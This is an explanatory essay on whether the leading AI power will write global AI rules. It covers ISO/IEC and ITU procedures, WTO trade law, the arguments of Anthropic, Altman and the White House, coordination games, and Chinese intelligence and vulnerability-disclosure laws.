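# Who sets the technical rules of advanced AI: the US-China argument and its evidence

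## What are the technical rules of AI, and who writes them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which used to need human judgement, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. The United States and China build most of the strongest of these systems, and their governments compete over the rules by which other countries will build, test and use them. Many Western strategists argue that the country with the most advanced AI will write those rules, and that a democracy should therefore stay ahead. Whether this leadership argument is sound depends partly on what the rules are and who has a vote on them. Engineers, companies and governments write the rules in many places at once, although public debate often treats "setting the standards" for AI as a single act. Much of what they write is not binding at first.

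### Four kinds of rule

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or connect a technology. It becomes a formal standard when a recognised standards body approves it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, published one such standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses, including how to assess their risks. It does not specify how accurate or safe a particular system must be.

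A de facto standard is a design that becomes the common one because most people use it, and it needs no approval. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) gives the QWERTY keyboard and the MP3 audio format as examples. In AI, the format in which other programs send requests to the models of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has spread in a similar way. Many rival developers, including DeepSeek in China, built their services to accept requests in that format because their customers' software already used it. A standards body may approve such a design afterwards, as ISO did with the PDF file format.

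Laws bind everyone within a jurisdiction, and a state enforces them. One example from the survey of AI rules in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) is New York City's Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated tool in employment decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, written or unwritten. Leading AI developers, for example, expect a company to test a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and to publish the results. Where no law requires this, a company that skips the tests risks little more than its reputation.

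Faveri and colleagues class standards, codes of conduct and principles as "soft law", as opposed to the "hard law" of legislatures and regulators. A document can move from one category to the other, and much of the political interest in standards comes from that possibility.

### From proposal to published standard

Suppose engineers in one country want an international method for measuring how often a speech-recognition system gets words wrong. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, so the engineers would normally begin by persuading their own country's body. The current edition of the joint ISO/IEC Directives sets out the rest of the process (ISO/IEC, 2026).

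The national body submits a proposal with a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The countries that participate in the relevant committee then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee of seventeen or more countries, at least five of the approving countries must also promise experts to work on the project, so a proposal that interests only its sponsor normally fails. A vote against the proposal counts only if the country gives its reasons.

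A working group now writes the text. According to ISO, its members act as independent experts, not as national delegates. Drafting takes time and skilled staff, so participants are not equally able to contribute. Sheehan and Feldgoise observe in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) that whoever produces the early drafts often has an outsized effect on the final standard.

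When the experts agree, the draft goes to the national bodies, which normally have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before its chair finds that there is consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it does require general agreement and no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection is sustained and whether the objector is important enough, and even a sustained objection is not a veto. If there is doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote can be enough to move a revised draft forward. The chair therefore has discretion, although objectors can appeal.

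All national bodies then vote, again over twelve weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty participating countries and thirty others voted, the draft would need at least twenty votes from the first group, and sixteen negative votes overall would defeat it, even if they all came from countries that had not worked on it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted, so a government that dislikes a standard for political reasons has to find a technical fault in it for its negative vote to count.

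If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, the text usually goes through one more ballot before publication. Teleanu estimates that the whole process typically takes between nine months, which is rare, and three or four years. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year. AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

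Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to use it. Teleanu stresses that a standard's importance depends on market uptake, and some standards never reach the market. Committees that cannot agree on one design sometimes publish several and let buyers choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did. Sheehan and Feldgoise regard voluntary adoption as the most important protection against manipulation, because an industry can usually ignore a standard it finds useless or unfair.

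### Who has a vote

At ISO and IEC, each country has one national body with one vote, so in their joint committee on AI the United States and China have the same voting power as Luxembourg and Rwanda. The US member, the American National Standards Institute, oversees the private organisations that write standards but writes none itself, while China's member is a government agency.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865 to connect national telegraph networks, is now a United Nations agency. Companies can join its standardisation arm, ITU-T, and help draft standards, but only member states may vote. *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T* (Campos, 2022), presented to study group leaders, describes two routes to approval. Standards with policy or regulatory implications take the traditional route. At least 70% of the states that answer a consultation must first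 authorise the study group to decide. The standard is then approved only if no state present opposes it, so a single government can block it.

Other ITU standards take a faster route, in which companies participate alongside states. If nobody comments within four weeks, the standard passes. If objections remain after further review and reach a meeting, the chair ultimately asks only the states, and two of them have to object to stop approval. By Campos's count, 83% of approved texts took this route and 4% took the traditional one. Between 2010 and 2021, the fast route took an average of ten weeks from the group's consent to the notice of approval, and ITU (2024) reissued the rules without changing the procedure. Formal votes are very unusual, and Campos had only recently seen his first in more than 25 years.

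The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. Companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei join it through one of seven regional or national standards organisations and vote in their own right. Governments influence it mostly through what their companies do. The ITU, an intergovernmental body, later incorporated 3GPP's specifications for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, into one of its own standards, endorsing a design that companies had already worked out among themselves.

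No general agreement determines which body deals with which subject. Teleanu describes how companies and governments look for the body where their proposal has the best chance, a practice known as forum shopping. A state with little support among companies may do better at the ITU, while a company with strong engineers but few friendly governments may prefer 3GPP or a private consortium. The number of seats or proposals a country has in one body is therefore a limited measure of its influence over a technology, and this applies to China's record too.

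### How a voluntary standard gains force

Patents are the most familiar way to benefit from a standard. A standard often includes technology that somebody owns, and anyone who implements the standard must license the patents essential to it, called standard-essential patents. Standards bodies generally require participating companies to license these patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The owner cannot shut out competitors, but it can charge royalties on products that use the standard. It also has a head start because its own products already fit the standard, while competitors have to adapt theirs. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, countries whose companies own a large share of the patented technology in standards gain both benefits on a large scale.

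This explains much of the interest in 5G, but it may apply less to AI. A mobile standard specifies radio techniques that every handset must use, while a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 specifies management procedures, which probably leave much less for a patent to cover. The royalties could be larger if AI systems come to depend on common, patented methods for exchanging data.

Governments can also make a standard a condition of doing business with them. A supplier can ignore a standard that a ministry names in its tender, but it will not win the contract. Faveri and colleagues include procurement, or public purchasing, in what they call the "power of the purse", and they report that American states have added procurement requirements to their laws on the public use of AI.

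A standard gains more force when a law refers to it. In the European Union, a regulation may point to standards that a company can follow to demonstrate compliance, or the authorities may ask European standards bodies to write them. The EU's AI Act, which requires documentation and monitoring for high-risk systems, relies on this method. A company may meet its duties in another way, but it must then prove that its approach is adequate. In the United States, standards can serve as a basis for regulation. In China, some standards are themselves mandatory, so the same standard can be voluntary in one country and binding in another.

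International trade law connects these national practices. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. When a WTO member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the member must use that standard as a basis for the regulation. A regulation that follows an international standard for a recognised purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member may rebut this presumption. A standard approved by ISO, IEC or the ITU can therefore influence the law of countries that took no part in drafting it.

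The obligation has wide gaps, and several of them matter for AI:

- A member may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, and the agreement counts national security among those objectives.
- Specifications for government purchases fall outside the agreement. A separate agreement on procurement deals with them.
- The agreement excludes services. A car or a medical device that contains AI is a product, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, so the duty may not apply to much of what AI companies sell.

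The agreement also does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. It defines an international body only as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Teleanu writes that ISO, IEC and the ITU are generally thought to qualify, which helps explain why governments care so much about these three. Governments rarely litigate under the agreement. By Teleanu's figures, they cited it in 56 of 606 disputes between 1995 and July 2021, and only eight of those 56 led to rulings. The rule can even protect a home market. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China can take a domestic standard through the ITU, where they consider the safeguards weaker, and then require foreign companies to comply with it in China as an "international" standard.

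### Standards that connect and standards that judge

Interoperability standards let separately made products work together, so they are useful only if others adopt them too. Examples include the protocols that carry data across the internet and the dimensions of shipping containers. A country that invents its own container size gains nothing if foreign ships and cranes cannot handle it. Each new user makes the common design more attractive to others and more expensive to leave. Several incompatible designs can coexist, as with electric plugs, but this adds costs for travellers and manufacturers. In AI, interoperability standards include the request format that DeepSeek shares with OpenAI and the methods by which one company's AI system might hand a task to another's.

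Standards for testing, safety and content, by contrast, can differ between countries and still work within each. They specify, for example, how to measure a system's errors or what it may show a user. New York can demand a bias audit whether or not Shanghai does, and one country can forbid an AI system to produce a text that another permits. Differences do raise costs, since a developer may have to run two sets of tests or offer two versions of a product, so the WTO agreement encourages members to accept one another's regulations and test results where these achieve the same purpose. A large market can also lead foreign companies to adopt its rules, but neither pressure forces a government to give up its own.

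The two groups overlap somewhat. An internet protocol that doesn't protect confidential messages makes surveillance easier wherever people use it, so a decision about connection can also be a decision about privacy. Still, the leadership argument is stronger for connection rules than for testing and content rules. A country whose companies establish the common way of connecting AI systems could leave others with little practical choice but to follow. To spread its testing and content rules, the leader would need some further means of persuasion or pressure, because every other government can keep writing its own.

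## Why do Western strategists think the leader in AI will write its rules?

Strategists who make the leadership argument usually begin with power and come to standards later. They expect advanced AI to change the balance between states, and they expect the state that gains most to decide how others use the technology. At its strongest, their reasoning has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give a great deal of economic and military power to the countries that have it first.
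2. The political system in which developers work shapes the rules they follow.
3. The leader's rules spread to other countries.
4. If the leader is a party-state (a state whose government, courts and major firms answer to one ruling party), the rules that spread will entrench repression.
5. Democracies are ahead, and they can stay ahead if they act in time.

These strategists conclude that democracies should make keeping the lead a policy goal. Someone who doubts that the leader's rules spread may still want to keep the strongest AI away from the Chinese Communist Party, because the party could use it for surveillance inside China even if no other country adopted its rules. That would be a reason to restrict what the party can build or buy, but not evidence that the leader writes the rules for Brazil or Indonesia.

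### How the argument took shape

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, made most of this argument before ChatGPT existed. Work (2019) wrote that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that the United States should respond as it had in the space race, partly because doing so would let it influence how other countries use AI. He asked the United States both to lead in AI and to shape global norms for its use, so he seems to have regarded these as separate tasks.

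Work was also vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of the commission's March 2021 final report, lists five dangers. Chinese firms could take market share from Western ones, and Beijing could gain leverage over countries that depend on its equipment. Authoritarian governments could use imported tools to tighten their control, and some elected governments might be tempted to do the same. Finally, the democracies could lose their cohesion as a bloc able to shape norms and standards.

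The commissioners thought it would take more than a technical lead to set the rules. They wanted a coalition of allies to work in seven areas, beginning with standards and norms. They also wanted a national plan that combined technical standards with foreign aid, development finance and export controls, and told Congress that this would need significant money. The Washington Times (2021) quoted their warning that technology could "fuel extremism at home" as well as strengthen authoritarian rule abroad. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they opposed a complete break with China and thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

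Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use it to expand their power, according to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* (Ma, 2024). He warned that if those states took the lead, they could force companies in America and elsewhere to hand over users' data. He wanted a US-led coalition to protect its lead with better security, build far more data centres and power plants, and set rules for AI exports and foreign investment. He pointed to bodies such as ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, as possible models for setting global norms.

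The European Union, China and even New York City already apply their own AI rules. Altman insisted that there was "no third option", but a world with several sets of rules is a third option, and it already exists. To support his argument, he needs a reason to think that this variety will not last.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, suggested one later that year. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the central passage of his proposal. A coalition of democracies would scale up its AI quickly and deny its adversaries advanced chips and the machines that make them. Military superiority would be the coalition's "stick". Its "carrot" would be the benefits of powerful AI, shared with more and more countries in exchange for their support, which would give other governments a reason to accept the leader's terms. Amodei called the strategy an "entente",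 a diplomatic word for an understanding between states. The physicist Max Tegmark, who attributes the term to Amodei and to the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, considers the strategy contrary to American security interests.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Amodei's company, Anthropic, developed the argument in much more detail in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures and asks American policymakers to choose between them. Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for it.

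Anthropic's best evidence on power comes from cyber security. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also thinks that an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks, so even a short lead might matter in a conflict.

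Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove dictatorships' dependence on human enforcers for repression. Dictatorships have always needed people to watch, inform on and arrest others. These people cost money and sometimes refuse orders or change sides, which limits how far a ruler can go. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. However, AI there has extended the reach of a large police force rather than replacing it. The prediction that AI will replace human enforcers is still a forecast, although a reasonable one if AI systems learn to do most office work.

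Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, meaning which countries put AI to work most effectively in business and government;
- global distribution, meaning whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, meaning which countries remain politically stable while AI changes their economies.

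It ranks intelligence first because better models attract customers and, in its view, have the largest effect on the balance of power. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

The argument that democracies can hold the lead depends on their advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close because they smuggle chips, rent foreign data centres that contain them, and "distil" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. US export rules don't prevent the renting, because they cover the sale of a chip but not its remote use. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, though it called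 such estimates uncertain. It argued that the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if Washington closed these channels.

In the favourable scenario, Washington does so. An American company releases a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, and the democracies use the interval to set rules and norms. Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Anthropic then describes a self-reinforcing cycle. Because the United States and its allies have the best AI, more countries want to partner with them. New partners enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the norms. Talented researchers move to where the best work is happening, and Washington gains leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. All this strengthens the lead, which attracts more partners.

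In the unfavourable scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones, that run cheap, second-best models on older chips, and Beijing gains significant influence over those markets. Anthropic goes further in its introduction to the paper, describing a scenario in which Chinese firms catch up with and even overtake American ones, and authoritarian regimes shape the rules of AI.

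The detailed scenario, in which Chinese models stay a few months behind, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the most advanced developer sets the rules. In that scenario, China gains influence through low prices and the number of countries that run its equipment, while the country with the best models loses influence. If Anthropic is right about how this could happen, distribution may matter more for rules than intelligence does, even though Anthropic ranks intelligence higher.

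Even in the favourable scenario, countries may well want American AI without wanting American rules. The European Union, an ally and a large customer, wrote its own AI Act. A new ISO standard can also take three or four years, longer than the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for. That lead would give American companies time to establish a common product design or a habit of testing, but many formal standards begun during it would still be in committee when China caught up.

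Some critics doubt that a long lead is possible. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* points out that Chinese developers tend to follow American ones within months and at a fraction of the cost, and concludes that neither country is likely to get far enough ahead to spread its values worldwide for long. Anthropic would answer that the gap is small because of smuggling and distillation, which a government can stop. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects more broadly to Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accusing the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

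### The White House and the largest ecosystem

Ten months before Anthropic's paper, the Trump administration wrote in the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Anthropic puts the most capable model first, while the administration emphasizes the size of the ecosystem. These criteria would favor different countries if American companies had the best models and Chinese companies had the most users.

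AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a public archive's copy of the main text, shows how the administration hoped to reach that size. The Commerce Department was to collect proposals from groups of companies for complete export packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help arrange the sales. The packages were for any country willing to join an American AI alliance, and the administration warned that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to America's rivals. It also wanted the United States to have leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter, because such models "could become global standards" in parts of business and research.

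These would be de facto standards. The administration was mostly defensive about the formal bodies. It complained that many international efforts had produced burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies with proposals on facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to argue for approaches that encouraged innovation and reflected American values. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used "standard" even more loosely. In the White House (2025) release announcing the plan, he said it would ensure that America "sets the technological gold standard worldwide", presumably meaning the product that everyone wants.

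The claim about the largest ecosystem is plausible for de facto standards but overstated for formal ones, because the United States has one vote at ISO no matter how many people use its software.

The plan also supports the premise that political systems shape rules, though perhaps not as intended. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. An elected government's power to rewrite its predecessor's rules is part of what makes it democratic, but it also means that a country that adopts American rules can't be sure what they will be after the next election.

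### A game in which both sides want to agree

Neither Anthropic nor the White House explains in much detail why a rival would accept the leader's standard. The political scientist Stephen Krasner offered an explanation for earlier technologies in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He found that in radio, telephone and satellite communications, states disagreed about which arrangement to choose, even though several would have benefited everyone compared with having none. Many scholars at the time thought international rules existed to solve a different problem, in which mistrust or poor information kept states from cooperating even though all would gain. The arrangements Krasner studied each lay on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and the states' relative power explained which one they ended up with.

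Suppose the United States and China each have a design for the messages that AI systems from different companies use to hand tasks to each other. Both countries gain if all systems use the same design, but each prefers its own because its companies' products already work with it. Game theorists call this situation the battle of the sexes, after an old example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The payoffs below use the numbers in MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*.

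| | China uses the American design | China uses the Chinese design |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American design** | US 3, China 2 | US 0, China 0 |
| **US uses the Chinese design** | US 0, China 0 | US 2, China 3 |

The outcome is stable if both countries use the American design or both use the Chinese one. In the first case China would fall from 2 points to 0 by switching on its own, and in the second the United States would. The payoffs don't determine which design they choose, and they may fail to agree. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each side insists on its own design 60% of the time without knowing what the other will do. The designs then match in only 48% of cases, and each side can expect 1.2 points, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other side's design.

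Moving first solves the problem. If American companies have already built their design into millions of products and can't easily change it, China no longer has to guess what they will do. It can follow for 2 points or refuse for 0, so it follows, and the United States gets 3. If Chinese companies had moved first, the result would have been reversed. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner 1988) describes this as a simple form of market leadership and contrasts it with committees, where the parties negotiate before anyone has made an irrevocable choice. The first mover's advantage depends on its choice being irrevocable, because China has a reason to hold out if it believes that American companies could still switch.

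The number of users can matter even more than the order of moves. Suppose the example also includes eight countries that don't care whose design they use. Each country gets one point for every other country it can connect with, and the United States and China each get an extra point for keeping their own design. Six of the eight have chosen the American design and two the Chinese one. If the United States keeps its design, China gets 3 points by keeping its own (two partners and the extra point) and 7 by switching (six partners and the United States). China should therefore switch, even if its design came out first and works better. If the numbers were reversed, the United States should switch. This example illustrates the White House's sentence, and in it the most advanced developer has no advantage unless being advanced also brings in users.

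Size can also help a country by leaving it better off if the two sides fail to agree. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, Henry Farrell (2024) recalls the political scientist Jack Knight's argument, drawn from games of this kind, that power shapes social rules more than most economists think. In the table, both countries get nothing if they fail to agree. But if the American home market were so large that the United States earned 2.5 points from its own design even when China refused it, the United States would never switch to China's design for 2 points. China, knowing this, would do best to accept the American design.

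But China also has a very large home market. If it too can earn 2.5 points alone, it has no reason to give way, and the world gets two designs. The leadership argument works best when the follower is small or depends heavily on foreign customers. That doesn't describe China, though many of the countries between the two powers are both small and heavily dependent on foreign customers.

### When the rules need not match

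In all these examples, two systems with different designs cannot work together. AI systems can work together even under different rules on testing and content, so the payoffs differ. Suppose each government gets 3 points for applying its own rule at home on what a chatbot may say about politics and 1 for applying the other's, plus 1 more if the two rules match, because developers then need only one version of their product. However early the United States announces its rule, China gets 3 points for keeping its own and 2 for following, so it keeps its own. The United States does the same. A government will follow the leader only if it gains more from matching than it loses by giving up its own rule.

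A leader can change this calculation for some countries. A government with no AI law of its own gives up little by adopting another country's, and a promise of chips or strong models might persuade it. Amodei's "carrot" works this way, and so could the export packages if Washington attached rules to them. A government that regards control of speech or surveillance as vital to its survival would give up a great deal by adopting foreign rules, as would a democracy that regards privacy as a basic right.

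Krasner's own cases point in this direction. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and those rules changed with the balance of power. States formed no common regime for broadcasting or for observing other countries from satellites, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. In those areas, a strong state could go ahead without the others' consent, which is a form of power, but it had not written rules that the others accepted.

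The leadership argument is therefore strongest for the rules that matter least to political freedom. A dissident usually has little reason to care whether engineers in Shenzhen or San Francisco designed the format for messages between AI systems. Rules on censorship and surveillance affect dissidents far more, but other governments can refuse those rules most easily. A party-state's lead would threaten people abroad mainly if its systems had such rules built in, or if governments that already wanted to repress could now buy better tools, and either could happen without China winning a contest over standards.

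### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who make this argument sell AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the national security commission as "stacked with industry insiders" and notes that it asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial suppliers. *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, similarly complains that Altman's proposals concentrated on government money for him and contained no concrete safety measures. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detects an undertone in his article that the industry should regulate itself. The day after the Action Plan appeared, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI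 Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise from technology executives.

Anthropic would benefit from its own recommendations. Limits on chips would hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its models from imitation. Support for exports of American AI would help it sell its product.

The companies can fairly reply that an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and that a chip maker, a cloud provider and a model developer have different interests. Nvidia, for example, loses Chinese customers under the export controls that Anthropic wants to tighten. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) records how far the industry had divided by July 2026. Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation, and for mandatory safety testing that would bind his own company too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted AI to be broadly available, to protect against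 control by a few companies and governments. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a petition for international means of slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. These differences over policy would be hard to explain if the leadership argument came from profit alone.

The objection is stronger against specific factual claims than against the argument as a whole. Anyone can check the game theory, and outside analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes, but how much distillation has helped Chinese developers is much harder to check. Anthropic can cite a former researcher at China's ByteDance and an article in the country's state-owned press, both of which describe the practice as a shortcut for Chinese developers. But most of the records that would show its scale belong to the American companies whose models are being copied, and the forecast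 of a 12 to 24 month lead depends partly on what those records contain.

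## Is the objection to China's political system or to Chinese people?

The objection behind the leadership argument is that powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of anyone whom nobody else can stop. China is the leading case because one organisation, the Communist Party, can direct the developers, the police and the judges at once. Anthropic says it is concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems" that have the strongest models, and that it has no quarrel with the Chinese people. It focuses on China because it considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded developers close to the frontier.

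People often confuse this institutional objection with a cultural one, that Chinese civilisation favours obedience and will produce obedient machines, or with an ethnic one, which treats Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion. If China had independent courts and competitive elections, the institutional objection would largely disappear, but the cultural one would remain. The ethnic objection would apply even to a professor in Michigan whose grandparents emigrated from Guangdong.

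### What Chinese law asks of companies

Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party activities, and the party's charter calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. In a state-owned company the branch has a formal say in major decisions, but in a private one it may do little more than hold meetings. Licences, investigations and stock market listings give the party more power over private firms than these branches do. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. They cited changes in regulation, and Ant did not fight the decision in court.

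A legal challenge would have had little prospect of success. China's constitution tells judges to decide cases without interference from government agencies or individuals, but party committees supervise the courts, and senior judges have publicly rejected judicial independence as a Western idea. Even so, companies win ordinary commercial cases, and citizens sometimes win against local officials. The press is also restricted. Newspapers need a licence and an officially recognised sponsor, yet in 2020 the magazine *Renwu* exposed how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to take risks in traffic, and the companies promised changes. Journalists have no comparable freedom to investigate how the security services use AI.

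Western officials most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7, in the translation quoted by The Diplomat (2019), requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Both articles refer to work done according to law, and Huawei's lawyers argued in 2018 that Chinese law does not let the state force a company to plant back doors in its equipment. An analysis in Lawfare gives reasons to doubt that these limits offer much protection. The law defines intelligence work so broadly that it covers almost any national interest, including economic prosperity and the survival of the regime. The authorities can also detain people who "obstruct" the work, and it is unclear from the law whether simply refusing counts.

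The wording of Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law may matter less than the argument over it suggests. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law partly codified what the intelligence agencies already did and makes clear that they support party rule. If so, a Chinese company faced similar demands before 2017 and would probably still face them if Beijing repealed Article 7.

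The duty's reach abroad is also disputed. America's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warns that Chinese laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms in China to help the intelligence services. In an exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian politician described a law that compels "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad". Article 7 contains no geographical limit, so this reading is possible. But Article 10, which the politician quoted in support, covers where the agencies may operate, not what emigrants must do for them. The law applies to citizens, not to everyone of Chinese descent.

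The rules on software vulnerabilities bear more directly on AI, because the newest models can find such flaws by themselves. The rules, which three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021, require vendors to pass vulnerability reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argue in *Sleight of hand* (2023) that China turns this reporting system into a weapon. In an interview with The World (2024), one of them said it was as if every American company had to report flaws to the civilian cyber security agency, and the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) then became partners in its database.

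Accounts differ on who must report flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes a duty on providers of network products, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) extends the two-day deadline to network operators. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* says the rules also cover the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups. A study that Jeffrey Ding quotes in ChinAI says the rules don't define a provider or specify how serious a flaw must be, and casts doubt on the ministry's ability to handle all the reports. The rules' purpose is also uncertain. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* says they leave room for opportunistic attacks, but that this is not their only function.

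Anthropic claims that the party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of its Mythos model. Ding grants that the claim has "some validity". But the rules require companies to report software flaws, not to hand over the model that found them, and it is unclear whether an AI developer must report flaws in other companies' software. To get the model itself, the party would have to use the intelligence law or its informal power over the developer, and it could probably do either.

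Democracies also make companies help their intelligence agencies. Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act obliges communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, and the NSA has kept software flaws secret for its own use. Yahoo challenged a forerunner of Section 702 in a secret court in 2008 and lost. But companies in democracies have more freedom to object. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, contested the order in court, and remained free to sell phones. No large Chinese company has publicly resisted China's security services in this way.

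### The same people under other governments

One way to test the institutional claim is to compare similar populations under different governments. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Gothenburg, rates 179 countries and territories every year, which makes this comparison easier. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically score each indicator separately. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines elections with checks on the government. A narrower index covers the courts, the legislature, the rule of law and civil liberties but not elections, so it more closely measures what people mean by unchecked power. The 2025 scores below come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

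| | Liberal democracy | Checks and civil liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| India | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Hong Kong | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The claim does not apply to Taiwan today, though most of its people descend from Chinese migrants. It would have applied in 1980, when the island was a one-party state under martial law. Taiwan's move to democracy since then is hard to explain if Chinese civilisation makes authoritarian government inevitable.

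Singapore is a more awkward case. About three-quarters of its citizens are ethnic Chinese, and one party has governed since 1959. It scores far below the United States on liberal democracy but about the same on checks on government. How much an objection to authoritarian government applies to Singapore depends on whether "authoritarian" means that voters can't easily remove the government or that courts can't restrain it. Advocates of the leadership argument rarely say which they mean.

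Rules can also change what the same people do. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese researchers spent about a decade dominating the leading hacking competitions and the schemes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Their success in foreign competitions ended abruptly in 2018 when China stopped them from taking part, although their skills had not changed.

The institutional claim also doesn't apply to Chinese researchers in Boston or London, who work under other courts and employers. Beijing may still put pressure on emigrants through relatives at home. A laboratory can reasonably respond by limiting access to its most sensitive systems and helping employees who come under pressure, but such pressure is not evidence about a particular researcher's loyalty.

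### Friendly autocracies

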